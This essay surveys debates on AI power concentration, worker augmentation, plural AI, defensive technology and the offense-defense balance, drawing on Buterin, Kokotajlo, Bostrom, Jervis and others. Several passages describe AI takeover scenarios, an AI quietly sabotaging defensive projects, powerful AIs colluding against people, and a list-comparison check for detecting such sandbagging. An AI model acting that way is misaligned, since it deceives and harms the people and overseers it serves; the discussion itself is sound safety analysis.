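Drago and Laine think people have at least a few years in which workers aided by AI can outdo AI alone. In April 2025, they used measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, to calculate that AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. Progress has since accelerated. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated that the length of task AI can complete at that level of reliability doubles about every four months, rather than the seven months Drago and Laine cited. At the faster pace, the seven years would shrink to about four, putting month-long tasks within reach in 2029. The measurements cover well-defined software tasks, and Drago and Laine expect AI to take longer to become capable of vaguer work that depends on local context.

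Their example of a successful augmenting tool was Cursor, a program that helps people write code while leaving them in charge. SpaceX later bought the company that makes it, and OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. Programmers who rely on such a tool also depend on whoever supplies the model behind it. This supports their case for open-weight models, but also suggests that a tool can spread widely while a few companies keep control.

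### Whether today's assistant trains tomorrow's replacement

The main objection to augmentation is that it may make automation easier. Suppose an insurance company gives its claims handlers an AI assistant that drafts each decision for a handler to correct. Her corrections provide examples of what an experienced person would do, and the fees her employer pays help fund a better version. She might change 30 of every 100 drafts in the first year but only 2 in the third. If the company can tell in advance which types of claim are still likely to need correction, it needs her only for those.

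Drago and Laine argue that augmentation is worth having even if it can't last forever. Voters and legislators need time to respond, and they would have very little if society automated most work within a single election cycle. More people could also use the extra years to acquire savings, skills and a share in AI businesses. Later generations may know more and have very capable AI to help them, so reaching that point with democracy intact would be a good first step.

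Extra time helps only if people use it, and the assistant keeps learning during those years. The authors therefore add that people should own and guard their local data. They argue that once AI can analyze almost anything cheaply, much of the remaining value will lie in information that AI companies cannot get. A small manufacturer might run an open-weight model on its own computers instead of sending its production records to a large AI company. It could sell some of those records, but should avoid a deal that permanently gives away its advantage.

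This advice suits the manufacturer better than the claims handler. Her employer usually controls the files she works on and the record of her corrections. Guarding data also works best for people who know something that few others know, and hundreds of her colleagues may know much the same things. Even if she could keep her knowledge to herself, the company would need only some of them to cooperate. The handlers would have to refuse together, through a union or a contract, so they would already need the bargaining power they were trying to preserve.

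For the longer term, Drago and Laine propose AI that follows its individual user's values and judgment instead of a company's general idea of what people want. Each person would have agents working on their behalf, and would receive the income those agents earn and pay tax on it. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or serving as company directors, so that people remain the ultimate owners.

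A customer would still need a reason to choose one person's agent over a cheaper one run by a large company. The agent extends the person's work as long as their taste or knowledge improves the result. Once their contribution adds nothing, any income they have must come from something they own, such as data, shares or computers. Owners cannot strike as workers can, and they rely on courts and governments to respect their property. The plan's success then depends mostly on its third part, democratic institutions.

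Drago and Laine founded Workshop Labs to build a version of this personal AI. The company says its product, Garden, trains a model on a user's emails, documents and calendar so that the model learns the user's voice, style and areas of knowledge. It promises "AI that makes you irreplaceable" and complete privacy. This is advertising, and doesn't show that customers have kept their jobs or earned more.

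The product is also a concrete example of the objection, since an AI that thinks just like its user, as the company puts it, could be an excellent substitute for that user if an employer got hold of it. Whether Garden protects a worker or helps replace her depends largely on who can use the model. Workshop Labs recently joined Thinking Machines, a larger AI company, according to Drago's biography at MATS, a research fellowship program. Laine also works there, according to his MATS biography. Thinking Machines' stated goal of making AI easier to understand and customize fits the founders' aims. But a startup's promise of privacy may have to survive changes in the business, so users have reason to prefer technical safeguards that a later manager cannot quietly remove.

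### Plural AI

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, also wants AI to spread widely, but mainly for safety. *Two AI futures to choose from* contrasts a "Singleton", one extremely powerful system built by whichever trustworthy people got there first, with a "Plural" world where almost everyone has access to many powerful models. The safety of a Singleton depends on its builders getting the design right, whereas people in a Plural world could use other systems to resist one that went wrong.

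Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He cites Pope Alexander VI, who argued in 1501 that the Church had to control printing presses because they could spread evil as well as useful books. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world. The story is a good reason to be suspicious when powerful people call a technology too dangerous to share. But it doesn't show how dangerous AI is, because a printing press could not plan or carry out an attack.

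Naam proposes that AI developers use each other's models as checks. Suppose each of three models misses 10% of another system's harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one harmful action in a thousand. If they learned from similar data and share a blind spot, they could all miss the same 10%. Having many models therefore helps much less if they are nearly alike.

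The AI safety researcher known as davidad takes this into account in a related proposal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he suggests a council of between 5 and 31 centers of power with different cultures, instructions and model weights, so that a single defector could not do decisive harm. But the members might learn to work together against the people they serve. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) warns that making each model well behaved is not enough once AI agents begin to collaborate.

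Naam's other main argument is that defenders need broad access to AI. He expects attacks on software to get worse in the near term because attackers adopt new tools quickly, but he thinks defenders have the advantage in the long run. Many attackers already get around the restrictions on closed commercial models. Keeping the best models from the public might therefore leave a small hospital without help finding its security flaws, while criminals still found ways to use them.

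AI can be plural even if some people have stronger models than others. Naam considers several competing companies with closed models much safer than a single company, and sees open-weight models as a further improvement. Competition would limit AI companies' power over their customers, who could threaten to leave, but it would do less for workers. If five companies compete to sell an insurer an automated claims system, the insurer gets a better price and the claims handlers still lose their jobs.

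Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. Drago and Laine's view similarly depends on how quickly a rogue AI could improve itself. They accept that if it could do so extremely quickly, the priority would be never to create one. If it improved more slowly, they think it would have a harder time taking over a world full of other capable AI systems, so spreading AI would make people safer.

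The evidence could come too late, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Naam's condition is therefore most useful if developers and outside testers look for such dangers before each release. It also sets a high bar, because a model that could not threaten humanity by itself might still help a person cause a catastrophe. For those cases, Naam relies on defenders having equally good tools and enough time to use them.

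## The case that defensive technology is not enough

Buterin and Naam expect defenders to have AI nearly as good as the attackers'. Their critics raise three problems. One company's AI might get so far ahead that it ends up designing everyone's defenses. Some weapons may have no good defense. And people could lose their influence without anyone attacking them.

### When the strongest AI builds the defenses

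In April 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In its darker ending, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and wrongly believes that its AI shares human goals. By 2030, a single AI system called Consensus-1 controls most of the world's industry. The system infects almost everyone with slow-acting engineered viruses, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

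Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects AI to take longer to develop than it does in the scenario, but accepts the timeline for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

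Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, tests that quickly tell infected people to stay home by a factor of 3, and a mild boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would stop, or nearly stop, even measles from spreading. But the factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap. At the low end of Buterin's range, a tenfold cut, measles would still spread. He doesn't promise humans a clean victory over a hostile AI, but he thinks a good chance of partially failing might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position and a lot to lose.

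He is similarly hopeful about defending against hacking, because developers could use AI to find flaws before they release their software. He wants people to have loyal AI advisers on their own devices to protect them against persuasion. A superhuman persuader would then face a person with an adviser almost as capable as itself. If time were short, politicians, civil servants and key programmers could get them first.

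These defenses can work only if local authorities run physical security without the leading AI controlling all of those authorities, the leading AI cannot hack every city or country at once, and people still want to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that the world would still meet these conditions by the time of an attack. He expects the leading companies to have absorbed or crushed their competitors by then. DeepCent might have an AI that could advise people, but it would be no more trustworthy than OpenBrain's. OpenBrain's AI would therefore design the filters, tests and vaccines, and it could do poor work on any that threatened its plans. It might even fund many defensive projects very publicly and neglect only those that would work. Kokotajlo compares this to OpenAI, which in his view does little to prevent a concentration of power. The public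 doesn't treat that as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what the company ought to do.

A second company might not solve the problem either. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive once AI was improving very quickly, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the defenders had missed or undermine their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but at least one of them would need trustworthy AI. He expects making AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months, which would make the company best suited to defend people also the most likely to fall behind.

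Kokotajlo thinks that holding out would not be enough to win. Even if France had an electricity grid that no AI could hack, it might still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could help someone seize power, disagreed, replying that a defender could tolerate a lag of about six months because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years, and so would a takeover. If a hostile AI needed three years to build enough robots and factories to manage without people, a rival that started six months later and needed two years to install defenses would finish six months before the attack.

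Davidson's reply works best if the attack requires as much construction as the defense. An engineered virus might need only one small laboratory, while protecting against it would mean fitting filters in millions of buildings. The defenders could then be too late even if their AI were as good as the attacker's. Researchers can measure how many months one model trails another, but how long a lag matters depends on what each side has to build. This is a strong reason to install defenses before very powerful AI arrives, as Buterin recommends.

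Davidson also suggested a way to catch sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would suggest that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Kokotajlo thought too few employees would agree on whether an omission was a sign of sabotage or just a difference of opinion. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought such checks could have a substantial effect if the whole company supported them. Kokotajlo agreed that such support would make the situation different, but he had imagined leaders who trusted their AI. Davidson doubted that a company would make that much effort. The check would also miss any defense that human experts could not think of.

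Finnveden also warned that several powerful AIs might all be untrustworthy and cooperate against people. Another commenter, abramdemski, added that even if there were hundreds of companies, they would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Davidson answered that one AI might gain by informing on the others, and that people could make it a credible offer because they have courts and laws to uphold a bargain. Finnveden favored trying this but thought people would probably fail to offer enough.

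Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on more than their debate might suggest. Kokotajlo accepts that slower progress would leave more room for defenses, that opposing all open-source AI becomes riskier, and that there are alternatives to building one dominant AI. He also suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in his story.

Buterin prefers protecting potential victims to hunting down attackers. Kokotajlo shares this preference where there is a choice, but points out that societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone enough body armor. He thinks superintelligence is similar, because weaker AIs might be untrustworthy without causing a disaster, but the most powerful ones must be trustworthy at all times.

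He therefore wants countries to govern the development of the most capable AI together. He believes attack generally beats defense in AI, but thinks joint governance could work anyway. He says it would be centralized only in the way the United Nations Security Council is. A commenter objected that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, which makes it a discouraging model for a treaty that needs both American and Chinese support. Buterin also favors a treaty on advanced hardware, so the two men differ mainly on how much people could do to protect themselves if governments failed to agree.

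### Weapons with no good defense

Defense can also fail without a large lead. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban physics research, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret. They might ban glass, but old pieces would lie around for years. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he considers this a matter of luck.

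Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people have many different motives. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

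A weapon could threaten civilization even if it took some skill to make. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years if five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a virus that could kill billions in a single release. If the same team could instead make only a small nuclear device in that time, he thinks most cities would probably survive, since each device could destroy only part of a city.

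Improving people's motives would reduce the risk of mass destruction only slightly. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, would carry out mass destruction even if certain to get caught. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization with a new weapon is unknown but lies between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 8,000 people are enough is then about 98%, compared with about 90% for 4,000. Halving the number of dangerous people therefore cuts the risk by less than a tenth, in line with Bostrom's estimate of 5% to 10%.

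Bostrom still favors differential technology development, and gives better monitoring of disease outbreaks as an example of work to speed up. But he thinks this approach cannot solve the problem alone if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep their advantage however far technology advances. In his view, only very effective policing, such as the constant monitoring that Buterin objects to, could then stop individuals in time. For conflicts between states, the world would also need much stronger global governance. Bostrom says he leaves out most of the arguments against such measures, and that this does not mean the arguments are weak.

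Defenders of d/acc can reply with Bostrom's own calculation. Policing is meant to reduce the number of attackers, whereas a defense can increase the number of attacks needed to cause a disaster. With clean air and quick tests, for example, many releases of a virus might die out by themselves. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable. Buterin adds that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack people. These replies are persuasive for many diseases and for badly written software, but much less so for a bomb that anyone could make in a kitchen.

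There are also options between leaving everyone alone and watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine to make it at home. This would restrict one dangerous step, but the approach only works when an attack depends on something scarce.

### Keeping dangerous AI scarce

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It proposes that technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses should be spread widely if they favor defense, but limited if they favor attack and could cause catastrophic harm. It considers the spread of technologies that favor attack but cause only local harm debatable.

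They place AI that can help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure in the last group. A virus can spread around the world while scientists are still looking for a cure. An attacker on infrastructure needs only one flaw that the defenders have overlooked, and power and water companies often run old software that they cannot easily stop to repair. Sometimes the company that wrote it no longer exists.

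Their first control would track advanced AI chips much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses that recorded each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would check that the chip was still there. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and switch itself off in an unauthorized country. It might need regular permission to keep running, as in Buterin's soft pause. But whoever gave that permission could refuse one owner and allow another, which Buterin designed his version to prevent.

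AI companies would also guard their model weights and block dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect companies to keep out the most capable foreign governments, because this could take years and drive away many talented researchers. They worry more about terrorists and about employees who believe all models should be free. In their view, publishing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing it to a rival superpower, because nobody can take back a published model.

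Chips are a good point of control because they are physical objects that few companies can produce. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its performance on standard tests. But cheaper training methods could undermine limits on chips, just as they undermine the cost thresholds that Buterin criticized. The limits may therefore work only temporarily, giving people time to build defenses.

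The rule for spreading technology also leaves room for d/acc, since better defenses can change which technologies it allows to spread. Hendrycks and colleagues note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can withstand attacks better than old industrial systems. A water company that could repair its software within hours would have less reason to fear outsiders with an AI that finds flaws.

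Limiting AI to responsible owners could still leave it with several owners. The same paper argues against a single government project to dominate the world, partly because rivals would probably attack the project before it succeeded. It predicts that several powerful states will instead deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt at dominance. This might protect governments from each other, but it would give citizens no new protection from their own government.

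Controls also need somebody to obey them. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, observe that every major framework for governing AI assumes an identifiable developer, deployer or operator. Decentralization can remove that party from several layers at once, including training, hardware and ownership, leaving what they call a "governance vacuum". If thousands of strangers train a model together and run it on scattered machines, a dictator has nobody to threaten, but people harmed by the model may also be unable to find anyone to sue. That would also weaken Buterin's proposal to make developers and deployers liable for damage.

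### Losing influence when nobody attacks

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without a coup, a weapon or a hostile AI. Like *The Intelligence Curse*, it starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and it applies this idea to culture as well as to economies and governments. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that depends on the company's taxes has reason to listen.

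Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar drift within companies. AI begins by writing emails, then runs projects, and later manages supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. A firm that insists on human decisions is slower than its competitors, so it either lets AI decide or loses business. People gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive.

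Bostrom's work helps explain why good intentions might not stop people from losing influence to AI. In one of his types of vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them. He imagines an action that saves people a small part of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. Losing influence is not the same as devastation, but the incentive is similar. A manager who lets AI make one more decision gets the whole saving, while everyone shares the loss of human influence.

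Encryption can keep intruders out of citizens' conversations with officials, but it can't make officials want to talk to them. Suppose a city's largest employer automates its offices, the newspaper replaces its reporters with AI, and the council comes to rely on taxes from a data center. Nobody has broken a law or read anyone's messages. The council may still stop returning residents' calls, even if they have clean air, encrypted phones and perfectly secure laptops.

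People can rely on a system without losing control of it only if some of them keep the knowledge and authority to intervene. People depend completely on electricity, for example, but engineers understand the grid and elected governments regulate it. AI is different because it could also take over the work of the engineers and regulators.

A better reply is that protection could keep the drift reversible. Drift may take years, so people could notice it, organize, and vote for limits on automation or for a share of its profits. Leaders who benefited from the drift might then try to watch or silence them. Private communication would then matter a great deal because it would give people a safer way to make demands, even though it had done nothing to prevent the drift. Leaders would still need some reason to meet those demands.

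### Decentralization with boundaries

In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers argues for sharing power among institutions that can check one another. He criticizes activists who want the communities most affected by AI to have authority over it. He does not mention d/acc, but some of his criticisms also apply to it. He doubts that voluntary agreement alone would let communities pay for shared computers, set technical standards and settle disputes. A small, well-organized group may also take over a community that has no safeguards against it. And a decentralized community can still be unfree if neighbors press people hard enough to conform, as the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville observed.

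Belshaw, summarizing the essay in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, says that decentralization works only within a framework that can coordinate local groups, set limits and intervene when something goes wrong. Chalmers's example is irrigation in eastern Spain, where farmers' associations share out the water in each canal and watch for cheating. A court in Valencia, which has met every Thursday for at least five centuries, provides basic rules and settles disputes between them but doesn't run the canals.

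Chalmers would leave most decisions about AI to bodies with relevant knowledge, such as medical associations, universities and open-source communities. Governments would handle a few larger problems, including the security of the most capable models' weights and limits on dangerous abilities. This would be compatible with much of d/acc, since a government could restrict a model that helps people make viruses while leaving citizens free to use encryption, run safer models and change providers.

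It is hard to keep the higher level within its limits. A government strong enough to stop a dangerous release is probably strong enough to suppress a harmless one. Chalmers responds that those who hold power should have to answer to several authorities at once. Without waiting for a new law, a medical board could refuse to certify clinics that use unsafe AI, an insurer could charge those clinics more, and a hospital could refuse to buy the product.

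This also partly defends against drift, because it gives people organized ways to say no. But Chalmers accepts that such bodies cannot end the concentration of the most powerful AI in a few companies. A reader's comment under the Cosmos Institute essay adds that institutions push back only when the people inside them can survive refusing. For example, a hospital that has dismissed its doctors can hardly reject an unsafe diagnostic system if every other system has the same flaw.

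## When defense beats attack, and whether that favors free societies

Buterin, Naam, and Drago and Laine want different things from AI, but they all count on defenders keeping up with attackers. They assume that people can shift the balance between attack and defense by choosing what to build, and can judge it separately for each kind of threat, such as hacking or disease. Buterin's program also depends on his claim that free societies do best when defense is easy. Scholars of war have debated similar ideas for decades, though mostly about armies.

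### How one country's safety threatens another

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined why countries that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race. A person can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors, but many measures that protect one country make others less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy too, Britain feared an invasion.

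The dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage. Jervis measures this by how much a country must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If 50 cents is enough for both countries, one can answer an extra $100 million with $50 million, the other may respond with $25 million, and the arms race soon dies out. If it takes $2, each response is larger than the last. Jervis also asks whether it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither country wanted.

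It also helps if countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't cross a border, so a neighbor has little reason to fear it. Many weapons are harder to classify. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Buterin noted how cheaply Ukraine had destroyed a large part of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Sea drones did some of the damage, and similar drones could sink merchant ships. Buterin is wary of military technology partly because a tool built for one war may be used in another.

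Jervis's examples give some support to the idea that people can deliberately shift the balance between attack and defense. Russia built its railways with a wider gauge than its neighbors used, which made it harder for invaders to bring supplies by train and for Russia to supply its own attacks. In 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This made it easier for each country to defend its home waters than to attack the other's. The arrangement eased tension for about a decade but failed once Japan set out to conquer its neighbors.

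Jervis's examples suggest that people often misjudge the balance. Before 1914, most European leaders expected short wars that the attacker would win, as in Bismarck's time, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Britain and France then expected defense to keep winning, until German tanks broke through in 1940. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early studies concluded that a $20,000 missile could defeat a half-million-dollar tank and that defense had regained the advantage. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a firm verdict. Experts had trouble judging even weapons that armies had already used, so forecasts about AI deserve more caution still.

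A partial shift toward defense might also do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense is very strong, because small armies are enough to keep the peace. When attack is very strong, war is likely but tends to be quick and comparatively cheap. They do worst in between, where they pay for large armies to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. This is a reason to be careful about military technology in particular, since civilian protections such as household air filters aren't meant to deter anyone and give others no reason to arm.

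### When both sides try harder

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann express the balance between armies as a ratio of costs. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if their technology stays the same. Suppose a country builds a wall along half of its border. An attacker can go around it. If the country doubles its spending and finishes the wall, it gets much more than twice the protection.

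Garfinkel and Dafoe find that as both sides add effort, the attacker often benefits at first, and the defender benefits once the effort is large enough. They illustrate this with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies hid where they would land, so Germany had to spread its troops along the coast. With much smaller forces on both sides, the Allies might have landed too few soldiers to achieve anything inland, while with much larger ones, Germany could have defended every beach where it thought a landing was likely.

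They expect the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any given one. The attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender misses. The chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*) for a single flaw. The chance that it happens for none of the 100 flaws is (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^100, so the attacker's chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^100.

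| Chance of finding any given flaw | Average number of flaws only the attacker finds | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

If better tools let both the attacker and the defender find 50% of the flaws instead of 1%, an attack that was already likely to succeed becomes almost certain to. Even when both find 99%, the attacker is no worse off than when both found 1%. The defender has to find 999 of every 1,000 flaws to bring the attacker's chance of success down to 10%.

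The top of the table also shows why defenders may feel that searching for flaws achieves nothing. When each side finds 1% of the flaws, the defender has missed 99 of every 100 that the attacker finds. The security researcher Eric Rescorla made a similar argument in 2005 and concluded that looking for flaws does little to stop attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe think his conclusion holds only while both sides find few flaws.

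The example leaves out a lot. It assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and equally useful, and that the defender repairs each one immediately. Like Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, it also assumes that one side's discoveries don't make the other's more likely and that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime. Their model further assumes that discoveries rise in proportion to effort.

Some of these simplifications make the defender's position look worse than it is. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and if they found exactly the same ones, the attacker would have none that the defender had missed. Other simplifications make the defender's position look better than it is. For example, a power company that takes a year to install a repair stays exposed to a flaw that everyone knows about. Programmers also introduce new flaws, and Garfinkel and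 Dafoe think the long run would clearly favor defense only if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also identify conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully protecting a point must stop an attack there, and the defender must eventually be able to fully protect every point. Until then, the attacker must have gaps to exploit, and exploiting just one must achieve something.

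Missile defense probably fails the condition that the defender can protect every point. If an attacker fires 10 missiles at a ship, and the ship fires two interceptors at each, with every interceptor having a 70% chance of hitting, then 9% of the missiles get through, or 0.9 on average. If the attacker fires 100 missiles and the ship fires 200 interceptors, 9 get through on average. The ship can't solve this by firing many more interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way. Drones might defend better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

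Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative as a warning. The United States spent heavily on this Cold War program to make nuclear weapons obsolete by shooting down incoming missiles, but a defense that let nothing through proved infeasible. Investing in defense therefore works best where attackers have a limited number of openings and defenders can practically close nearly all of them.

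### Whether a strong defense makes up for a weak one

Even a successful program would leave people better protected against some threats than others. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this need not be a disaster, because domains where defense wins can compensate for those where attack wins. For example, cannons made castles far less useful, but he doesn't think it's clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

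Nuclear weapons are an awkward case for this claim, because no country can stop a large nuclear attack. Jervis argues that deterrence has replaced defense. A government that attacked would expect to be destroyed in return, so governments have no reason to strike first and can feel fairly secure at a moderate cost. When he wrote, the United States spent less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct attack. But retaliation deters only attackers whom the victim can identify and who want to survive, and someone who secretly releases a virus may meet neither condition.

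Strong defenses in one domain help most when an attacker has to get past several barriers in a row. For example, a hacker who wants to use a laboratory's equipment to cause an epidemic might have to break into its computers, get a dangerous order past a DNA company's checks, and start an outbreak in a city with clean air. Securing the computers therefore also helps protect people from disease. If each barrier independently stops 80% of attempts, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, will succeed.

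The defender's odds are much worse when an attacker can choose between routes. Suppose a group tries a cyberattack, a virus and a bomb, and the defense against each again stops 80% of attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Raising two of the defenses to 99% still leaves a 22% chance, nearly all of it from the route whose defense did not improve. Secure computers, for example, do not stop a pathogen that a skilled person makes by hand. A group that knew which defense was weakest would try that route first.

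Preparations in other domains can still limit the damage once an attack succeeds. Buterin argues that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from the collapse of supply chains, so villages with their own food and electricity would save many lives even if no missiles were stopped. Such preparations help compensate for a failed defense by making disasters more survivable, but people would still need a defense against threats they could not survive.

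### Biology as the test

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology. They recall Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They fear that AI could help a similar group make a virus, which unlike sarin can spread from one victim to the next. Some AI systems, they note, already outperform experts on virology tests.

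An AI model that does well on a written test may not help a beginner in a laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

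The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have been no help or a great deal of help. Only about nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also doesn't show what a trained biologist could do, or how much newer models would help. It does suggest that lack of practical skill was still a substantial obstacle for beginners in 2025, which gives defenders some time.

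How well they could use that time depends partly on how quickly they can clean the air. Far-UVC lamps produce ultraviolet light that damages microbes but barely penetrates human skin, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on. Unlike vaccines, filters and lamps work on a virus that nobody has identified yet. Suppose fresh air replaces the air in an office twice an hour. If filters and lamps remove as much virus as six more air changes an hour would, the average amount in the air falls to about a quarter, which is the reduction Buterin hopes for from clean air. Cutting it to a quarter again would take the equivalent of 32 air changes an hour in total, which could be noisy and expensive. Cleaning a room's air also does less to protect two people talking face to face.

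Early detection may offer more for the money. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin suggests that better analysis of public information might have revealed Covid about a month sooner. If cases double every four days, they double seven times in 28 days, so acting 28 days earlier means facing 1/128 as many infections. Health workers might then still be able to trace and isolate most cases. But an early warning helps only if governments act on it quickly.

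Buterin says many useful biological defenses need at most about $5 billion in public money. That could pay for a lot of research and monitoring, but divided among the roughly six million commercial buildings in the United States alone, it would come to less than $900 each. This amount might buy a few portable filters for a small shop, but it wouldn't refit a hospital. Factories would also need years to make enough equipment, and electricians would need years to install it. Most of the money would have to come from owners who wanted fewer colds and less smoke in their buildings. This makes Buterin's point about tools that help people thrive especially important here.

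By Jervis's cost test, biological attack still has an enormous advantage, since a small group might spend thousands of dollars on an attack that takes billions to defend against. But that test is most useful when the two sides have similar budgets. If a terrorist group has $1 million and the world can spend $50 billion on protection, defense can win even when it costs 50,000 times as much as attack.

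Defenders against contagious disease also have an advantage that programmers lack. A single overlooked flaw can be enough to break into a computer, but an epidemic can't sustain itself if the average infected person infects fewer than one other, even if some buildings still have stale air. This doesn't help the people infected in those buildings, or protect anyone against toxins and microbes that don't pass from person to person, where every building needs its own protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work.

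The balance between attack and defense therefore differs from one biological threat to another. For an airborne virus, a deliberate program of filters, lamps and monitoring could plausibly shift the balance far toward defense, if it started years before the attack. Clean air would do little against a disease that mosquitoes carry or one that destroys crops. Hendrycks and colleagues' rule for deciding which technologies to spread is hard to apply when the same AI model helps design both vaccines and viruses.

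### Mountains, castles and subjects

Some history supports Buterin's view that easy defense favors liberty. Mountains helped keep Switzerland independent even when Germany and its allies surrounded it during the Second World War. Jervis describes how security can make a government more tolerant. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could be relaxed about revolutions abroad. Austria had strong neighbors and feared that revolts would spread across its borders, so its leaders claimed a right to interfere in other countries' politics.

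Switzerland's mountains kept out foreign armies, but they did not protect people from rulers inside the country. The city of Bern ruled Vaud, a French-speaking region that is now its own canton, from 1536 to 1798. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

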